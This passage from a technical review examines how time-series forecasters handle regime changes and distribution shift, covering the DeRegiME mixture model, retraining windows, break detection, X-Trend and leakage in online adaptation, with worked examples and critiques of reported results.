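Here $\pi_r$ is the probability of regime $r$, which the gate, a part of the network, computes from the window. All regimes have the same central forecast, $\mu$ plus a correction $\delta$, but each has its own scale $\sigma_r$ and tail thickness $\nu_r$. A switch to a turbulent regime therefore widens the forecast but hardly changes its direction. The gate can also compute different regime probabilities for tomorrow and for next month.

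The distribution $t$ is Student's t, which gives extreme outcomes much more probability than a normal distribution does. A move of at least five standard deviations happens about once in 1.7 million days under a normal distribution, but about once in 470 days under a Student's t with $\nu=4$, the heaviest tail that DeRegiME allows.

The correction $\delta$ comes from a Gaussian process, a method that gives similar corrections to similar situations. DeRegiME measures the similarity of two situations $a$ and $b$ as

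$$K(a,b)=\sum_r \pi_r(a)\,\pi_r(b)\,K_r(a,b),$$

where $K_r$ is their similarity within regime $r$. Take two regimes and set each $K_r$ to 1. If both situations have a 90% chance of being a crisis, their similarity is $0.81+0.01=0.82$. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, it is only 0.18. What the model learns from errors in a crisis therefore has little effect on its calm forecasts.

### The Nasdaq test

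The test most relevant to the crash used daily closing levels of the Nasdaq. The training data ran from 1990 to June 2014, and the test data from 26 December 2017 to the end of 2024. The models forecast the next 24 trading days. Wood and colleagues built DeRegiME on three existing networks and compared it with versions of those networks that output a single distribution. The table gives the negative log density, where lower is better.

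| Underlying network | DeRegiME | Single Student's t | Single normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| DLinear | 0.854 | 0.879 | 0.927 |
| TimeMixer | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0.997 |

DeRegiME did better than the single Student's t with two of the three networks and worse with the third. The average improvement was 1.4%, with an uncertainty of 2.6 percentage points from variation between training runs. DLinear, the simplest network, scored better with a single Student's t than either of the other two did with DeRegiME. On this series, the choice of network mattered at least as much as the mixture of regimes.

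The paper's main result is an average improvement of 20.3% across ten datasets, but percentages are misleading for this score. It can be close to zero or negative, so a small change can produce a large percentage. One dataset, of electrical transformer temperatures, has an average improvement of 102%, and without it the overall average would be 11%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to whole distributions, doesn't have this problem. It improved by 3.0% across the ten datasets and by 1.3% on the Nasdaq.

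*Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* criticizes regime models for changing several components at once, which hides the source of any gain. The DeRegiME study removed components one at a time from the PatchTST version, but reports only averages over all ten datasets. CRPS rose by 1.5% with normal errors instead of Student's t, by 2.3% when all regimes shared the same scale and tails, and by 4.3% with a Student's t mixture and no Gaussian process.

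Cutting DeRegiME to one regime raised CRPS by 23.8%, but this probably overstates the value of multiple regimes. The plain network with a single Student's t distribution was only about 4% worse than DeRegiME, so the one-regime version must have had some other problem.

None of these scores separates the crash from the rest of the seven-year test, so they can't show whether DeRegiME improved forecasts in March 2020 or made them worse on calm days. The study's plots show that the gate's probabilities for 24 days ahead shifted around the crash, while those for one day ahead changed less. These shifts show that the gate reacted to the crash, but not that it gave advance warning. The main tables also leave out GARCH and the last-value forecast, both strong baselines for a share index.

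### A crisis unlike any in the data

An adversary that reweights past data can't give weight to events missing from that data. If every crisis in the training data began with a banking panic, the soft minimum prepares a model for banking panics. It may also help in a pandemic if pandemics and banking panics produce similar price movements, but the training method doesn't guarantee this.

Another form of robust training lets the adversary move observations by a limited amount, measured by the Wasserstein distance. The adversary can therefore create conditions worse than any in the data, but only ones close to the data. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) adapts this method to data that drift over time, and finds that the necessary limit depends on how fast they drift. Someone still has to choose the limit in advance, and a higher limit makes the model more cautious in ordinary periods too.

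DeRegiME can only model a new crisis using regimes learned in training. Suppose its most turbulent regime has a scale of 4% and the heaviest allowed tails, which gives a 90% interval of ±8.5%. If returns in a new crisis are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12%, that interval covers only 52% of them. Coverage would be 42% if the regime had normal tails at the same scale, so heavy tails help, but the interval is still far too narrow. Per-window normalization should widen it as turbulent days enter the context window, but only slowly, because the window is 336 days long.

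A fairer test of preparation would leave out an entire crisis, as Kim and colleagues did with option volatility. Researchers could train DeePM with and without the soft minimum on data that exclude 2008, then compare the two versions' losses in that crisis. They could compare DeRegiME with a single Student's t in the same way, and score the calm years before the crisis separately.

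## Can a forecaster adapt after the environment has changed?

A forecaster can recover from a change once it has enough data from the new conditions, but that data takes time to arrive. A model that learns quickly from recent values also fits their noise. Methods range from refitting the whole model a few times a year to updating its parameters at every step.

### Refitting on a schedule

The simplest method is to retrain the model at fixed intervals with the latest data included, so nobody has to decide whether anything has changed. But new data are at first a small share of the history. If the bakery has 1,000 days of sales averaging 100 loaves and the average jumps to 160, refitting the historical average 30 days later raises it only to 101.7. Refitting more often would hardly help, because the old days would still outnumber the new ones.

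In ordinary conditions, frequent retraining seems to matter little for global models, which learn from many series at once. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) finds that accuracy stays stable with much less frequent retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds that retraining less often doesn't make forecasts less stable and may make them more stable. Neither paper shows that it is safe to skip retraining after a break. Amazon's attendance network, however, gained slightly from weekly retraining.

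Refitting can also change a forecast when the data has barely changed, because networks start from random parameters. Planners then can't tell whether new data caused the difference. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues averaged the parameters of the best few versions from each training run, which cut the spread between repeated runs by 42%. They also suggest drawing training windows more often from recent history so that a refit responds faster to a shift.

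### How much history to keep

Shortening the training window removes old data altogether. Suppose the bakery's daily sales scatter independently around their average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the average moved by $\delta$ loaves $m$ days ago. If the bakery estimates the current average from the last $k$ days, with $k\ge m$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\delta^2\left(1-\frac{m}{k}\right)^2 .$$

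The first term is variance, which falls as the window grows. The second is the squared bias from the $k-m$ old days. A window shorter than $m$ days has no bias but more variance. The table uses $\sigma=15$ and a change ten days ago.

| Days in window | Average moved by 5 | Average moved by 15 | Average moved by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 911 |
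| 100 | 22.5 | 184.5 | 2,918 |

After the large jump, a few old days ruin the estimate. After the small one, it pays to keep some of them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

$$k^*=\frac{m}{1-\sigma^2/(2m\delta^2)},$$

as long as $2m\delta^2>\sigma^2$. That is 18 days for a shift of 5 loaves and barely more than ten for a shift of 60. If $2m\delta^2$ is smaller than $\sigma^2$, as it is for the first four days after the small shift, the bakery should keep its whole history. In practice, of course, neither $m$ nor $\delta$ is known.

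More complex models need more data, which makes the training window harder to choose. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on a model's avoidable error with three parts: how badly the best model of its type fits, how uncertain the model's parameters are, and how far the distribution moved during the training window. In one of the paper's examples, the true relation drifts by $\eta$ per period. Ignoring constants, the best window is $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for a linear model and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for a flexible one. With $\eta=0.0001$, the linear model's best window is 100 periods and the flexible model's is about 250. The flexible model therefore has to use older data, and if the drift is fast enough, the linear model predicts better despite its poorer fit.

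Capponi and colleagues forecast the share returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. In the three recessions of that period, a linear model fitted to the last 64 months beat a random forest fitted to the full history in more than half of the industries. They then built a procedure that compares candidate models in pairs and chooses how much recent data to use for each comparison. Its $R^2$ against a forecast of zero was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window.

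The procedure's gains varied across recessions. In 1990 it scored 0.027, the shortest window scored 0.009, and the medium and long windows scored below zero. But the best long window nearly matched the procedure in 2001 (0.117 against 0.125) and in 2008 (0.039 against 0.041), so old data apparently did little harm in those two recessions. The test ends before the Covid-19 crash.

A forecaster can weight each part of the past separately instead of using a sharp cut-off. In *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift*, Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues (2023) first train an LSTM on the whole history. They then search for the sampling pattern that works best on the most recent stretch of data, and use that pattern to retrain one layer. The pattern can favour a distant episode that resembles the present. The method can't respond to a shift until the recent stretch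 includes some of the shifted data.

The error fell by 8.4% on average over five datasets. Retraining the same layer without reweighting reduced it by 6.7%, so most of the improvement came from the second round of training. Reweighting helped further on Covid deaths, where the error was 0.074 with it, 0.088 with plain retraining and 0.103 for the original network. It made forecasts worse on taxi data.

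### Detecting the break first

A detector checks the data for evidence of a change and triggers a response, such as restarting the training window. One common method computes a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two regimes explain recent data with how well one does. For a shift of known size in the bakery's average, the logarithm of this ratio grows by about $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per day after the break. Suppose the bakery acts only when the data are 1,000 times as likely under the new average, a log ratio of 6.9. Detection then takes about one day for a shift of 60 loaves, 14 days for a shift of 15, and 124 days for a shift of 5.

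Missing the smallest shift does little harm, since it adds 25 to a daily squared error of 225. The shift of 15 does more harm, doubling the error for two weeks before the alarm. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms, each of which makes the forecaster discard useful history. Even after a correct alarm, the forecaster has only a few days of relevant data.

### An outlier or a break?

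A bakery's 160 sales in one day might come from a wedding order or from a competitor closing for good. The bakery should adjust its later forecasts only in the second case, but the sales figure is the same in both.

Suppose one-off orders happen on one day in 50, lasting changes happen on one day in 1,000, and both bring sales of about 160. After one such day, a one-off is 20 times as likely as a lasting change, so the chance of a lasting change is about 5%. Two such days in a row could be two one-offs, with a probability of $1/2{,}500$, or one lasting change, with a probability of $1/1{,}000$, so the chance of a lasting change rises to about 70%. After a third day it is 99%. The forecast that minimizes squared error is 103 loaves after the first day, 143 after the second and nearly 160 after the third.

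Three days are enough here only because the one-offs are independent. If a festival can raise sales for a week, three busy days are much weaker evidence of a lasting change, and the bakery may not be able to tell until a festival would have ended. The Amazon team's length rule, which treats a long enough anomaly as a lasting change, has the same problem. Raising the required length delays learning after a break, but if it is too short, a week-long closure will distort later forecasts.

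Covid-19 fits neither category well, because it lasted too long to ignore but many of its effects faded. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues warned in June 2020 that the end of the pandemic could bring another abrupt change, and that forecasters would then have to separate the pandemic's effects from the rest of their training data.

### Borrowing from similar episodes

If a new regime resembles an old one, a network might respond without changing its parameters. Wood, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Learning Patterns in Financial Time-Series for Trend-Following Strategies*, built X-Trend, which trades 50 futures contracts by comparing recent prices with past episodes. It works in four steps:

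1. A detector moves through each contract's history in windows of 21 days. It fits one Gaussian process to the whole window, then two with a change point between them, and cuts the history where the second description is at least nine times as likely.
2. The system draws 10, 20 or 30 of the resulting episodes at random from any contract, using only dates before the forecast.
3. An LSTM summarizes each episode, including the returns that followed each day. Attention compares the current prices with every episode.
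4. A second LSTM combines the result with the current prices and chooses a trading position between −1 and 1.

If $s_j$ is the similarity to episode $j$, that episode's weight is $e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$. Three episodes with similarities of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights always add to 100%, so a situation unlike every episode still gets matched to the closest ones, though later layers can learn to ignore the match.

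The network can begin responding as soon as its inputs start to resemble a past episode. Its parameters changed only every five years, when the team retrained it on all data since 1990. The baseline was a similar network without the episodes. The table gives Sharpe ratios for 2018 to 2023.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Following each contract's 12-month trend | 0.23 |
| Baseline network | 2.27 |
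| Baseline also trained to forecast a normal distribution | 2.43 |
| X-Trend, median of 27 variants | 2.40 |
| X-Trend, best variant | 2.70 |

The paper's headline result is that the best variant's Sharpe ratio was 18.9% above the baseline's. The other variants ranged from 2.8% below the baseline to 16.9% above it. Changing the baseline's training objective, without using episodes, raised its Sharpe ratio by 7.2%, slightly more than the median variant's gain of 5.6%. Cutting the history at change points beat using episodes of fixed length in only seven of 12 matched comparisons.

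Wood and colleagues averaged ten training runs but did not report how much the runs varied. A five-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, roughly the same as the best variant's lead, though the comparison is more precise if the two strategies' returns are correlated. The test also leaves out trading costs. DeePM, a later network by three of the same four researchers, includes them, and its Sharpe ratios in a similar market were below 1.

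X-Trend also did better than the baseline in the Covid-19 crash. Both strategies began to lose money on 29 January 2020. X-Trend's largest loss from its peak was 26%, and it recovered in 162 trading days, while the baseline lost 34% and took 254. X-Trend therefore recovered about 1.6 times as quickly, although the abstract describes it as twice as quickly. This is a single event, and the chart compares the baseline with only one of the three types of X-Trend.

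### Learning from outcomes that haven't happened

Online updating changes a deployed model's parameters at each step, using the error of its latest forecast. But the full error of a forecast for the next $H$ steps isn't known until $H$ steps later. For example, a model that forecasts steps 6, 7 and 8 at step 5 can't learn from the full result until step 8 (Zhao and Shen, 2024, *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*).

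The delay before a forecast can be fully checked can be as long as the crisis. If a model had forecast the next 22 trading days at the S&P 500's peak in February 2020, the complete outcome would have been known only one trading day before the market's low.

Several influential studies ignored this delay and updated the model on the previous step's full target before all of its values would be known. With a horizon of 24, this leaks 23 of the 24 values the model is about to forecast. When Zhao and Shen updated three models only after the real outcomes were known, the models' mean squared errors were 107% higher on average. OneNet had the lowest errors of the three with the leak. Without the leak, its error on a dataset of transformer temperatures rose from 0.17 to 1.34, and it became the worst of the three at every horizon on three of the five datasets.

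*Act Now* (2024) also reports that online updates can make forecasts worse once the leak is removed. Protocols still varied as of May 2026. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that models adapt only to targets that have been fully observed.

### What remains without the leak

Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, enforced the delay in the published code of four adaptation methods. All four freeze the main network and train a small add-on with gradient steps. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts of the next 24 steps, with each outcome available as soon as it is complete. ETTm1 and ETTh2 contain measurements from electrical transformers.

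| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| Linear filters | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
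| Last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |

On ETTm1, all four methods improved on the frozen network. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant gain was 0.5%, for TAFAS on traffic. On electricity, all four made the forecasts significantly worse. Real data often arrive even later, because someone has to check and process them. When outcomes were delayed to four times the horizon, COSA's error on ETTh2 rose to 2.130, and TAFAS did worse than the frozen network on traffic.

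Fentazi and colleagues propose the linear filters as an alternative that needs much less computation. Each filter corrects the frozen model's forecast with a small regression and multiplies the weight of old observations by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. Old observations fade gradually rather than dropping out of a short window, and the filter's memory is about $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps. The team ran six filters, with memories from 100 steps to the whole history, and took the median of the six corrected forecasts and the uncorrected one.

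Always using the filter with the best record so far did much worse. In a test with a linear network, it raised the error on the weather data from 1.41 to 10.52, because the outcomes that would show a filter was failing arrived too late. The median doesn't depend on outcomes, but it fails when most of the filters are slightly wrong, as they were on ETTh2 with longer delays. A related linear method, which shifts weight back to the frozen model when its own errors grow, avoided that failure. It also had the lowest error in the table on ETTm1, ETTh2 and weather, at 0.562, 1.065 and 0.610.

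Results from November 2026 look more favorable to updating. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and updated networks in 45 combinations of network, dataset and horizon, all with the proper delay. It reports that plain gradient updates to the whole network lowered the squared error in 42 of them. For PatchTST forecasting 24 steps ahead, the reduction was 27% on ETTh2 and 17% on ETTm1, but at most 1.5% on weather, electricity and traffic.

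Updating improved poor models the most. On electricity data, it cut an older convolutional network's error from 57.8 to 6.3, while PatchTST scored 4.2 without updates. Fentazi and colleagues trained PatchTST with two different recipes. Without updates, its error on electricity data was 119.6 with one recipe and 4.8 with the other, a bigger difference than any adaptation method made. Training a model well initially may therefore matter more than updating it later.

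*Unmix Drift* and the method of Zhao and Shen avoid some of the delay by using the current window before its outcome is known. Both methods compare this window with the latest one whose outcome has arrived, and a second network turns the difference into a temporary change to the forecaster's parameters. This network learns from earlier shifts which change suits which difference, so it can make a poor change when a shift is unfamiliar. Zhao and Shen shuffle the training history to create more varied examples.

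The approach often helped. For PatchTST on traffic 24 steps ahead, *Unmix Drift* reduced the error from 0.378 to 0.334, while plain updates reduced it only to 0.376. But on ETTh2 at 96 steps, plain updates did better, with an error of 5.770 against 6.032. Li and colleagues don't report a last-value forecast. Their best error on ETTh2 at 24 steps was 1.858, while repeating the last value gave an error of 1.120 in the other study. The two studies split the data differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that the baseline is worth adding.

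### Adapting without outcomes in financial markets

Some methods adapt without using outcomes. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, tested two of them on a convolutional network. The gentler one uses the last 64 windows to update the means and standard deviations with which the network rescales its internal values. The stronger one trains the scale and offset applied after this rescaling, taking five gradient steps a day.

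Without outcomes, the gradient steps need another goal. When the network forecasts whether a price will rise or fall, the goal is to make its probabilities more decisive and to keep them stable when the input changes slightly. Entropy measures indecision:

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability of a rise. It is 0.67 for $p=0.6$ and 0.33 for $p=0.9$. When the network forecasts a number, the goal is to give similar forecasts for slightly altered copies of the same window and to stay close to a running average of its own earlier versions. A penalty limits the daily change in parameters. On days when the network is unusually uncertain, the method only refreshes the means and standard deviations.

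These goals reward confident and consistent predictions, whether or not they are accurate. A network that wrongly predicts a price rise can lower its entropy by assigning that rise a higher probability. The adapter that failed on San Diego weekends also used no future values.

In the market test, the network was trained on data up to 2016 and scored on its daily forecasts from 2020 to 2025. SPY and QQQ are funds that follow the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100. The table gives the share of days on which the network forecast the right direction.

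| Method | SPY | QQQ | Euro–dollar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Refreshed statistics | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Gradient steps | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

Each figure is based on at most about 1,500 trading days, so its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The differences for SPY and the euro are well within that margin. The clearest result is on QQQ, where gradient steps reduced the network's accuracy and left it worse than a coin toss.

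For SPY, Diebold–Mariano tests on the forecast losses seem to contradict the table, where gradient steps had the highest accuracy. In the tests, gradient steps were significantly worse than no adaptation, and refreshing the statistics was significantly better. Overconfidence could explain this, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, while accuracy depends only on whether the predicted direction is right. The results may also come from different runs. For the euro, the paper labels refreshed statistics as significantly better, but by its own definition the positive test statistic means they were worse.

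Wu and colleagues split the test period into the pandemic (2020), high inflation (2021–23) and recovery (2024–25). They report that adaptation improved SPY forecasts mostly in the pandemic and early recovery, but they show this only in charts of moving averages and give no score for each period. They also report that gradient steps reduced errors when they added a slow artificial drift to transformer data, but that errors stayed large after abrupt changes in the data's cycles. Readers can't confirm this comparison from the paper's table, which lists a different method for each kind of shift. The difference would make sense, because rescaling can follow a gradual change in level or spread but can't make a network learn a new cycle.
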